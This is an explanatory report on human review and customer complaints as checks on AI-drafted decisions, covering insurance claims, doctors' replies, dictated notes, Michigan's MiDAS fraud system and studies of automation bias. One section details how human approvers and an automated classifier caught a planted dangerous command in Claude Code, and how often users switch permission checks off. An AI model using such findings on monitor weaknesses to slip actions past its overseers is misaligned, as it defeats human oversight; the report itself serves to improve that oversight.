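# Reviewer rotation and customer flag queues as checks on AI-drafted decisions

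## What are reviewer rotation and customer flag queues?

Reviewer rotation and customer flag queues are two ways for an organisation to check decisions drafted by an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Each draft is a decision about a person or a case, such as a refund, a denied insurance claim, an account ban or a reply to a patient, and a human may approve, change or reject it. Under reviewer rotation, the organisation changes who checks these drafts, by shift, case, type of case or role. A customer flag is a report, complaint or appeal from someone who thinks a decision about them is wrong, and the flag queue holds these flags until a member of staff looks at them.

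Reviewers check an AI-drafted decision before it takes effect, while customers can flag it only afterwards. Many organisations rely on both checks to make up for the AI's errors. Whether this works depends on how many wrong drafts each check catches, and on whether customers would notice and bother to report the errors that reviewers miss.

### From draft to correction

The insurer Allianz runs a system of this kind in Australia. Since July 2025, its Project Nemo has processed claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food that spoiled in a power cut. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* follows an imagined customer, Laura, who loses power for 20 hours at her home in Adelaide and claims $250. Seven AI agents, programs with one task each, handle the claim. A planner starts the work and a cyber agent handles data security. A coverage agent verifies that Laura's policy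 includes spoiled food, a weather agent looks for a storm that matches the claim, a fraud agent checks for signs of fraud, and a payout agent calculates the amount. An audit agent then summarizes the results for a human, who makes the payment decision. The claim reaches this final review less than five minutes after Laura files it. Before Nemo, such a claim could take four days or more.

Allianz's example ends at the payment decision. Suppose the weather agent searches the wrong district and finds no storm, so the system drafts a denial. The reviewer gets a summary showing a valid policy but no weather event that matches the claim. If she compares the district in the weather result with the address in the file, she will see the mistake and reject the draft. If she approves the draft, the insurer sends Laura the denial.

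Laura has to rely on what the insurer gives her at that point. Australian insurers that reject a claim must give written reasons and explain how to complain, according to the Queensland Law Handbook (2022), and on request they must provide the service providers' reports they relied on. Laura knows that a storm hit her street, so she complains, and her complaint is a customer flag. Australia's financial regulator expects a firm to acknowledge a complaint within 24 hours or one business day, or as soon as practicable, according to the law firm Mallesons in *Updated internal dispute resolution requirements*.

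An acknowledgement only confirms that the flag has arrived. The next step is triage, in which someone sorts the flag by urgency and decides who will handle it. Organisations often set a service level for triage, a promised time such as "flags triaged within 48 hours". Laura's denial still stands after triage, until a handler reopens the file, finds the wrong district and pays the claim. Insurers can take up to 30 days to resolve a complaint, according to the Insurance Council of Australia, though they must name the person assigned to it and report progress at least every 10 business days. If the insurer turns the complaint down, Laura can take it to an outside body, the Australian Financial Complaints Authority.

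Some decisions never reach a reviewer. Allianz fully automated 49.7% of its pet insurance claims in Germany in 2025, according to its *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. The system sends uncertain cases to human experts, and customers can always reach a human contact. But if the system settles a claim wrongly with high confidence, customer flags are the only one of the two checks that can catch the error.

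### What the reviewer and the customer can see

Of the two checks, only review can prevent harm, because the reviewer sees the draft and the file before release. But the file holds only what the customer sent and what the system collected, and in a set-up like Nemo she first reads a summary written by another AI agent. If the summary gives "no weather event" without the district and date of the search, she has to look them up before she can compare them with the address. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which sets out a way to evaluate systems that read financial documents, calls for a compact packet of evidence with each output, containing the extracted value, the exact words it came from, their place in the document and the system's confidence. The reviewer should also be able to open the source image and reject the system's reading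 of it.

Laura, the customer, cannot see the file, the weather search or how the insurer treated her neighbours, but she knows what happened in her kitchen. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, argues more generally that the people a system affects have first-hand knowledge that developers and auditors often lack. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) therefore recommends appeal mechanisms and feedback forms alongside human review. Customer flags arrive only after the decision has taken effect, and they can mislead, since a customer may also flag a correct decision she dislikes.

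### Errors, catches and false alarms

Researchers divide the mistakes people make when using automated aids into two kinds. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) defines an error of commission as following incorrect advice, and an error of omission as missing a problem that the aid did not flag. The distinction comes from Mosier and colleagues. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts that they treated both errors as forms of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. Laura's reviewer makes an error of commission if she approves the denial because the summary reports no storm. Suppose instead that Laura had attached a letter from the electricity company confirming the outage, and that the system never read it. A reviewer who approves the denial without noticing the letter makes an error of omission.

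Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the New York courts' rules on AI, applies the same two terms, commission and omission, to the draft itself. A fabricated citation is an error of commission that a lawyer can catch by looking it up, but a missing precedent is an error of omission, and nothing on the page points to it. Williams concludes that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work, so reviewing the output cannot suffice "even in principle".

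Williams's point seems too strong for a refund or a small claim. The file is short, and a reviewer who reads it before the summary can spot the electricity company's letter. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. Williams's point does hold when the missing fact is outside the file. If Laura never sent the letter, the reviewer can't find it however carefully she reads, and the insurer will probably learn of it only when Laura complains.

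To judge a reviewer, an organisation has to count what happens to wrong drafts and to correct ones. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* separates four outcomes:

- the reviewer detects and corrects a machine error;
- the reviewer accepts a machine error;
- the reviewer needlessly changes a correct output;
- the reviewer cannot settle the matter and escalates it to someone else.

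Two measures follow from these. The catch rate is the share of wrong drafts that a check stops or corrects:

catch rate = wrong drafts stopped or corrected ÷ all wrong drafts

A false alarm is a correct draft that a reviewer or customer treats as wrong, and its rate has a different denominator:

false-alarm rate = correct drafts treated as wrong ÷ all correct drafts

An escalated draft belongs in neither count until somebody decides it. Each rate means little without the other, because a reviewer who approves everything raises no false alarms but catches nothing, and one who rejects everything catches every error but makes the AI useless to the organisation. Williams likewise measures reliance on a tool by how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output, and considers the second more critical.

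### Why rare errors are harder to find

A hypothetical firm's AI drafts 10,000 decisions a day, of which 1% are wrong. Both figures are made up, and a real system's error rate may be far higher or lower. The firm's reviewers spend nearly all their time on drafts that deserve approval, which makes it harder to spot the few that don't. Patrick Hall of the George Washington University School of Business described the problem to the trade newspaper American Banker: "If every day you come to work and you check this thing and nothing's ..."

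Besides letting their attention wander, people become less ready to call something a problem when they expect few problems, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which 57 students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous "blast" cells and others. After two blocks in which half the images were blasts, one group sorted twelve blocks of 80 images in which 10% were blasts. The students knew the proportion before each block. At 10%, they missed 51.1% of the blasts on average. As blasts became more common, misses fell and false alarms rose.

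Pooling the answers did not rescue the rare cases. When the researchers took the majority verdict of seven judgments per image, the miss rate at 10% went up. The reason is simple arithmetic. If each of three people is right with probability *p*, and they judge independently, the majority is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is smaller than *p* whenever *p* is between zero and one half. A majority vote amplifies whatever the typical person does, including missing the target. (A second reviewer who can stop a draft alone is a different arrangement, since nobody can outvote her.)

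The participants were students looking at cells without an AI draft, and their targets were ten times as common as wrong drafts are at the illustrative firm, so the 51.1% figure should not be applied to refunds or claims. The effect probably runs in the same direction there, since researchers have also found it in radiology and airport baggage screening.

### Four practices called rotation

"Rotation" can mean four things in the review of AI drafts, and they address different weaknesses. All four have some counterpart in the EDPS's guidance, including its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), which EU institutions can use to assess their own oversight.

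**Relieving a tired reviewer** means having someone rested take over the same work. The checklist includes a maximum workload per shift and "cool-down" periods for people who handle high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. This should help if reviewers miss errors because they are exhausted, but if they miss them because the AI is nearly always right, a rested reviewer will soon miss them too.

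Reviewer rotation means giving a case or a type of case to someone new. For example, a reviewer who has approved food-spoilage claims for months moves to travel claims, and a colleague takes her place. The checklist recommends rotating operators across tasks to avoid habituation, the dulling of attention that comes with repetition. The EDPS notes that the scholar Laux has also proposed term limits or rotation for supervisors, because people who oversee a system for too long may come to share the interests of the organisation that runs it. The drawback of rotation is a loss of expertise, since the new reviewer knows less about what a normal food-spoilage claim looks like.

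**Alternating between doing the work and checking it** means that the same person decides some cases from scratch and reviews AI drafts of others, which should keep their judgment in practice. The checklist calls for something close to this, periodic tests of how operators decide without the system. But it also calls for people on oversight duty to do no other tasks. Alternation can fit that rule if reviewers switch by the day or week, but hardly fits it if they switch within the hour.

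**Adding a second reader** is what administrators call the four-eyes principle. It isn't strictly rotation, because the first reader stays and another joins. The EDPS describes two versions. In sequence, the second person sees the first one's decision and confirms or challenges it. In parallel, both judge the case without knowing what the other decided, so the first verdict can't influence the second. Either way, the organisation pays for two readings of each draft, while under the other practices it may pay for only one.

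### The advice to rotate

In June 2026, American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reported that Leigh Coney, founder of WorkWise Solutions, recommends that banks rotate AI reviews among different teams and name a weekly "AI skeptic" to look for verification errors. Arizent's *Leigh Coney* describes the firm as advising on and building AI systems for wealth and investment companies. The skeptic role combines two of the practices above, since it adds a reader and changes who that reader is. Coney also suggests occasionally bringing in outside experts, because they lack the familiarity that breeds complacency.

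Many bankers share the worry behind the advice. For its *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), Wolters Kluwer asked 230 US banking professionals, most of them at director level or above, which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework. Automation bias came first with 34%, ahead of misaligned incentives (27%), a skills gap (21%) and "shadow AI", the unauthorised use of AI tools (17%). Respondents were choosing among these four factors, and the survey did not measure how often their reviewers approve a wrong draft. Wolters Kluwer also sells compliance products to banks. The survey is good evidence that bankers are concerned about automation bias, but it does not show that rotation reduces it.

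American Banker cites no trial for Coney's advice, and the EDPS cites none for its checklist item on rotating operators. Rotation could plausibly help, because a newcomer has not yet learned to trust the system on a given type of case. But she may bring the same trust in AI from her previous post. In *Human review*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asks for manageable caseloads, reviewers with the authority to challenge decisions, and a log of every override with its reasons, but does not mention rotation.

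## How often do reviewers catch a wrong AI draft?

Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which drafts are wrong, and in daily work nobody knows that. Researchers therefore either plant known errors in the work they give reviewers or recheck finished work using better evidence than the reviewers had. They have found catch rates from about one error in seven to about nine in ten. Anyone applying one of these figures to refunds or claims needs to know how the researchers measured it.

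### One dangerous command among routine prompts

The largest recent experiment comes from software development. Claude Code is a programming tool in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes code and runs commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, the tool asks the developer to approve a command before running it. As with AI-drafted decisions, the AI proposes an action and nothing happens until a human agrees. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that subscribers on several plans would get a different default, auto mode, in which an automated classifier checks the commands and blocks those that look dangerous.

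Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with a study of 1,053 paid testers. A research vendor recruited them for what they knew as a coding study, which took place in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one routine prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

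The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Anthropic also reports how the two checks overlapped. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that the classifier let through. It follows that both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110. Together they would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. If their mistakes had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Six is a small count, but it suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people. An organisation that puts a human behind an automated check therefore can't assume that the human will catch the usual share of the errors the check misses.

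The testers also caught less later in the session. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures compare different people. The drop may reflect declining attention, but the testers who had clicked through 50 prompts before seeing their planted command may also have been the quickest and least careful from the start. Planting several commands in each session would show whether the same person gets worse.

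There are other reasons for caution. The testers were not working on their own code, and a developer who could lose her own database has more reason to read the prompt. On the other hand, the testers may have read more carefully because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic was arguing for a product change, and it gives no false-alarm rate for either check in the experiment, which makes the 89% hard to judge. But even if developers working on their own projects caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate, they would still miss most of them.

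It is less clear how far this applies to a claims department. Developers answer prompts in the middle of other work and see little more than a line of code, whereas claims reviewers have the whole file and reviewing is their job. The 13.6% is best read as a warning about quick, repetitive approvals, which some claims departments rely on.

### What an approval rate can tell a manager

Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, though it accepts that most of the commands are probably safe.

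An approval rate doesn't show how many wrong drafts reviewers catch. If ten of 1,000 prompts are dangerous, an illustrative figure, users who approve 97% of the prompts reject 30, which could include all ten dangerous commands or none. Similarly, a manager who learns that her reviewers approve 97% of refund drafts can't tell whether the AI is good or the team is inattentive until she knows which drafts were wrong.

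The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts a task, so it is hard to argue that they simply trust whatever it produces. They push back when Claude shows them something they have a view on. A plan describes a whole piece of work in terms the developer can compare with what she wanted, and she sees far fewer of them. But she may reject a plan because she prefers another approach or has changed her mind, so the 39% does not measure errors caught either.

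Some users also no longer see permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point switched on a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. A catch rate measured only on the prompts people see therefore overstates their overall protection. The same would be true for a claims team whose software lets reviewers approve drafts in bulk.

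### Doctors and AI-drafted replies

A reply to a patient is closer to a refund letter or a claim denial, because a professional reads a full draft, edits it and sends it in her own name. Biro and colleagues tested this situation in 2025, in the experiment mentioned earlier. According to PcMED Project's summary for clinicians, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each faulty draft, and only one doctor fixed all four.

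According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts exactly as the AI had written them. At least 65% of the doctors failed to fix each error, so a fifth or more must have edited the draft and left the error in. An organisation that treats edits as proof of review would count those drafts as reviewed, but the patient would still get the wrong answer.

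The doctors' opinions of the drafts were no better a guide. When asked afterwards, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

The study had only 20 doctors and four errors, so one unusually subtle mistake could shift the average a lot. The doctors also weren't answering real patients. The share of faulty drafts was high, at more than one in five. If doctors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer, as the students in the blood-cell experiment did, their catch rate in ordinary work could be lower than the third they caught here.

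In hospitals that have tried such drafts on real messages, by contrast, clinicians ignore most of them. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers several live pilots in the United States, including three in which clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts. In the pilot with 17.5% use, they used only 2.6% with little or no editing. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals at a large health system in New York used 19.4% of their drafts between October 2023 and August 2024. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also found low use across the live pilots it covered, and a near-universal need for edits before sending.

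Use was higher at a Dutch academic hospital. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) followed 100 clinicians there for 16 weeks in 2024. Clinicians had to choose between the AI's draft and a blank reply, and could not send the draft straight away. They started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies. In 43% of those, they kept a tenth or more of its text, which comes to about a quarter of all replies. Departments differed widely, with neurologists starting from the draft 95% of the time and oncologists 21%.

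These figures measure how often clinicians used the drafts, not how often they caught errors. Clinicians drop drafts for many reasons, such as the wrong tone or a missed question, but dropping a draft also removes any error in it. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI writes 100 faulty drafts, and that clinicians use 20 of them and fix the error in a third of those. About 13 faulty replies reach patients. If clinicians use 80 of the drafts and still fix a third, about 53 do. Part of the safety in these pilots may therefore come from clinicians using few of the drafts, and that part shrinks as use grows.

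Careful review also uses up some of the time that a draft saves. In the Dutch hospital, clinicians who kept a substantial part of the draft spent a median of 74 seconds writing, against 88 for those who started from a blank reply. But they took longer to begin, 53 seconds against 34, and the total time did not differ significantly. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) likewise reports that errors and unnecessary detail in the drafts give doctors more editing to do. A hospital that introduced drafts to save time has a reason to want less reviewing and editing, even though this is how clinicians catch errors.

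### Dictated medical notes

Human review has done much better elsewhere. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes that 144 doctors had dictated in 2016 at two American health organisations. Speech-recognition software transcribed each recording, a professional medical transcriptionist edited the text, and the doctor who had dictated the note reviewed and signed it.

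To find the errors, the researchers made their own transcript of each recording, playing the audio repeatedly and at different speeds, and compared it with the note at all three stages. Two practising physicians then judged which errors were clinically significant, meaning they could plausibly change how someone reads the note and so affect the patient's care. In one case, the doctor said the bile duct was obstructed and the software wrote that it was not.

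| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors in total |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-recognition software | 138 of 217 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 of 217 (14.7%) | 41 |
| Signed by the doctor | 17 of 217 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists, whose whole job was to correct the text, reduced the number of clinically significant errors in the notes by 91%. The signing doctors then roughly halved the number that remained. These are net figures, since a person who edits a note can also add mistakes.

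The doctors reviewed the notes inconsistently, sometimes signing them without fixing problems a colleague had already marked. When transcriptionists could not make out a word in a recording, they typically left a visible blank for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen of the signed notes still contained such blanks, and in three of those notes the missing word was clinically significant.

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference. That is fair, but it doesn't justify expecting the same reduction from a doctor working alone with a current tool. Newer systems record the whole consultation, and a language model writes the note from the transcript for the clinician to review and approve, usually without a transcriptionist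 in between.

The errors have changed as well. In 2016, the software wrote that a patient had been "driving an Academy" instead of a Camry, and a reader could see that something was wrong without hearing the recording. A language model writes fluently even when it is wrong. O'Kane and colleagues report invented content in 1.47% of note sentences and omissions affecting 3.45% of transcript sentences. If nobody corrected them, 44% of the invented sentences and 16.7% of the omissions were serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Like Williams, they consider omissions especially hard to spot. The 2018 result is historical evidence of what two rounds of review could do when the errors were clumsy and there was a recording to check them against.

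### Michigan's fraud findings

The most telling case for public decisions is MiDAS, a computer system that Michigan's unemployment agency used from October 2013 to August 2015. It looked for discrepancies between claimants' records and employers' reports, and accused people of fraud. MiDAS followed fixed rules called logic trees, and a federal judge later called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It is still relevant to AI drafts because it decided some cases alone, while others also went to an investigator.

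The state's Auditor General examined the system in 2016. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reported that judges had upheld the agency in only 8% of the fraud cases in the audit's appeal figures. This does not give the error rate for everyone, because people who appeal are more likely to have a good case. Later that year, Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had been wrong in 93% of the cases the state had reviewed so far.

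*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's own review of 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. A reversal meant that the finding of fraud was wrong, but the claimant could still owe money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not meant to deceive anyone.

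The drop from 85% to 44% isn't enough to work out the investigators' catch rate, because the review covered only accusations that had led to a penalty and left out any that an investigator had dropped. Suppose that 85 of every 100 cases sent to investigators were wrong, the same share as among the computer's own findings, and that the investigators kept all 15 sound ones. For 44% of the remaining findings to be wrong, the investigators must have missed about 12 errors and caught the other 73, or 86%. But the agency may have sent them a different mix of cases. If only 44% of those were wrong from the start, the investigators could have approved every one and produced the same result. Their catch rate could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 86%.

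The top of that range is unlikely given how the staff worked. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan said that staff could decide fraud cases using the same logic trees as the computer. Those rules required a finding of fraud whenever a claimant failed to answer a questionnaire in time, which left a human examiner little to decide. An examiner reviewed lead plaintiff Patti Jo Cahoo's file and opened a fraud case, which led MiDAS to post a questionnaire to Cahoo's online account. Cahoo did not respond, and a year later the agency found that she had committed fraud and demanded $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380.

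The agency's reasons for its reversals support the same conclusion. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) breaks down the first 6,872 reversals among cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged the claimant's wages over a whole quarter, so someone who worked for six weeks, lost her job and then claimed benefits would seem to have earned money in every week of her claim. Because averaging was agency practice, an investigator who followed it carefully would have confirmed the error. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. Another 22.5% of the reversals were based on information the agency got only after the original decision. In the 5% where there had been no overpayment, a more attentive investigator would have found the mistake in the file,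 and perhaps only in those.

Appeals did little to make up for this. They resolved 4,955 of the period's fraud cases, about 7%. The court found that many claimants learned of the accusation only after the deadline to appeal had passed, because of errors in notifying them.

### What separates high catch rates from low ones

The transcriptionists, the doctors and the software testers differed in several ways, so their results cannot show how much each difference matters, though they do narrow the possible explanations.

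The transcriptionists could check a recording of what the doctor had said. In Michigan, a week-by-week record of wages would have settled many cases, but the agency often found it hard to get from employers. A claims reviewer is in the transcriptionists' position if she can open the policy, the photographs and the weather record, and closer to the Michigan investigators' if she has only the AI's summary. But evidence isn't enough by itself. Most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even though it was on the screen in front of them.

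Lack of time is probably part of the explanation. Zhou and colleagues note that clinicians are under pressure to spend less time on documentation and often review their notes only superficially. In simulations that O'Kane and colleagues describe, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. If the illustrative firm with 10,000 drafts a day allowed that long for each, it would need 750 hours of review a day, or about 94 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. At 30 seconds a draft, it would need 11 people. A firm that adopted AI to save labour will be inclined towards the shorter review, and its reviewers are then unlikely to match the transcriptionists.

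Knowledge of the subject seems to matter less than one might expect. The doctors who signed the dictated notes knew the medicine and had spoken the words themselves, yet they left about half of the remaining significant errors in place. The primary care doctors missed two thirds of the faulty replies. The transcriptionists, by contrast, had skill and practice in checking text. The comparison is a little unfair to the signing doctors, because they saw only the errors that a professional had missed, which were probably the hardest to catch.

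Finally, catch rates were higher where errors were more common. The testers saw one dangerous command per session and caught 13.6% of these commands. Four of the doctors' 18 drafts were faulty, and the doctors caught a third of the faulty ones. Nearly every raw dictated note contained an error, and the transcriptionists removed about nine in ten of the serious ones. The blood-cell experiment is better evidence for this pattern because the researchers deliberately varied how common the targets were. An organisation whose reviewers spend seconds on each draft and rarely see a wrong one should assume that they miss most errors, unless testing has shown otherwise. But frequent errors help only reviewers who have a way to recognise them. In Michigan, most of the computer's fraud findings were wrong, and investigators working from the same rules still put their names to almost 10,000 false ones.

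## Why do reviewers defer to the AI, and what reduces it?

Researchers and practitioners offer five reasons a reviewer might accept a wrong draft even when, like Anthropic's software testers, she has the evidence in front of her. She sees the AI's answer before forming her own, checking takes effort, the AI has usually been right, its text reads well, and her employer notices delays more than the errors she catches. Experiments support the first three reasons well. The last two are plausible but largely untested.

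### Starting from someone else's answer

A draft gives the reviewer a starting point, and people who start from a given answer tend to finish close to it, even if it is wrong, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested how 1,339 Greek teachers responded to a wrong score. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers marked correct or incorrect, and a suggested score of 5 out of 10. The suggestion was too harsh in one version, where four answers were correct and the work deserved 8, and too lenient in the other, where only one was correct and the work deserved 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the score came from either a colleague or an AI system, then asked for the teacher's own score.

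When the suggestion was too harsh, the teachers' scores were on average 1.4 points away from the fair one if they thought a colleague had made it, and 1.6 points away if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and background, the estimated difference was 0.3 points, or 22% of the gap for suggestions attributed to a colleague. When the suggestion was too lenient, the gaps were 1.9 points for a colleague and 1.8 for an AI, and the difference was not significant.

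The gap under the human label may matter more than the 22%. The suggested score was three points off, and teachers who thought it came from a colleague still ended up nearly a point and a half from the fair score, even though the answers were already marked for them. Anchoring on any earlier score would produce this result. The experiment can't isolate anchoring, because every teacher saw a suggested score and some may have had other reasons for their scores, such as giving credit for effort. But it suggests that reviewers would also miss many errors in drafts written by people.

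It is less clear why the AI label mattered only for harsh scores. Goulas and colleagues think teachers took strictness as a sign of competence. But the teachers rated the AI's ability only after entering their own score, and even in the harsh version they rated it, on average, below a human colleague's. If the result carries over to insurance, reviewers would be slower to reverse an AI's wrongful denial than a colleague's. That is a large extrapolation from a survey in which each teacher graded one exercise and no student's mark depended on it.

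### The cost of checking

Suppose that 1% of drafts are wrong and that a five-minute check always finds the error. A reviewer then spends 500 minutes on average, more than a working day, for each error she finds. If 10% of drafts are wrong, she spends 50 minutes. A reviewer who skims may therefore be responding sensibly to how rarely careful checks find an error.

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, cites earlier work showing that people trust an automated system more than they should when its output is harder to verify. Even a small amount of extra work can matter. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025; published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2026), 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The workers believed an AI had extracted the figures, but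 the researchers had written them by hand to control the errors. Each worker checked ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

Half the workers could flag a figure just by marking it as incorrect, while the other half also had to type the correct value. The second group flagged fewer figures, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though this difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model. The extra step seems to have made people more reluctant to object without making them worse at telling correct figures from incorrect ones.

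On many review screens, a reviewer can approve a draft with one click but has to write a justification to reject it. The British regulator's advice to log every override with its reasons produces a useful record, but it also makes rejecting a draft more work than approving it. Beck and colleagues suggest that one group should judge the AI's output while another corrects whatever the first group flags. An organisation could also ask for a short reason for some approvals, so that agreeing is not always easier.

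Lack of effort does not explain every miss. The workers caught 82% of the spelling mistakes, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that broke the reporting rules, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen. They spent about as long on wrong figures as on correct ones. A claims reviewer who doesn't understand a policy exclusion will probably miss a draft that misapplies it, however long she looks.

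### Trust built on a good record

A reviewer who has seen the AI get hundreds of cases right has good reason to expect it to be right again, but she may check less as a result.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. Every reader saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the study cannot show how much of the drop came from that run and how much from seeing any suggestion at all.

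*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) comes closer to separating the two. In the study, 175 students classified 60 images of fictitious tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI labelled each image and was wrong on ten, all with the same 40-to-60 mix of dark and light cells. Students given no information about the AI's accuracy made more mistakes on the last five of these images than on the first five. Their deference grew as they saw more of its mostly correct advice.

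Those students, who had received no accuracy information, later estimated that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time. This was fairly close to the true figure of 17%, and closer than the estimates of the two groups that had received the information. Yet they still followed many of the AI's errors. Similarly, a reviewer may know that one draft in 100 is wrong but not know which one.

Claims about an AI's accuracy can also create trust. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which participants compared faces with an AI's help. Researchers told them different accuracy rates while the AI's real accuracy stayed the same, and participants followed it more when they thought it was more accurate.

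A very short track record may not be enough to change reviewers' minds about AI. In the emissions experiment, the first three figures were either all correct or all wrong, and this did not affect how the workers handled the next seven.

### Polished text and fear of delay

A language model can write a wrongful denial as smoothly as a justified one, so a reviewer might take good writing as a sign that the facts are right. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but notes that the studies it found did not test it directly. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* also raises this concern.

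There is some indirect evidence that polished wording makes reviewers defer to the AI. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians deferred to a language model even when it was wrong. But they may have deferred because of the model's reputation or because they saw its answer before settling on their own. A direct test would give reviewers the same wrong decision in polished and in clumsy wording, and compare how often they caught the error in each version.

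The argument about blame is that reviewers defer because they risk criticism for checking a draft and get little credit for catching an error. If a reviewer holds up a correct draft, her manager sees a late case with her name on it, whereas a wrong draft she approves may go unnoticed unless the customer complains.

The term "moral crumple zone" comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. Dovetail's *Avoiding the moral crumple zone* explains it as a human taking the blame when an automated system fails, even if she had little power to prevent the failure. Fear of that blame could make a reviewer more careful, but fear of causing delay would make her less so. The teachers and the emissions workers had no manager waiting for the next case, so their results do not show which fear would have the stronger effect in a busy claims department.

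### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

If anchoring causes the problem, the obvious remedy is to have the reviewer decide before seeing the AI's draft. Researchers call this a form of cognitive forcing, a step that makes someone think before accepting a machine's suggestion. Other forms include checklists and timers that prevent a quick response.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing methods on an AI-assisted task. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that they recruited 200 people online. The methods reduced over-reliance compared with showing people the AI's explanations. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the methods that worked best were often those participants found frustrating or cumbersome.

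Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, with 48 physicians, 18 of whom were final-year medical students. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them the AI had reached 96% accuracy in validation, but had set its advice to get steadily worse. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, then on 60%, 50% and finally none. Half the physicians saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The rest classified each recording alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

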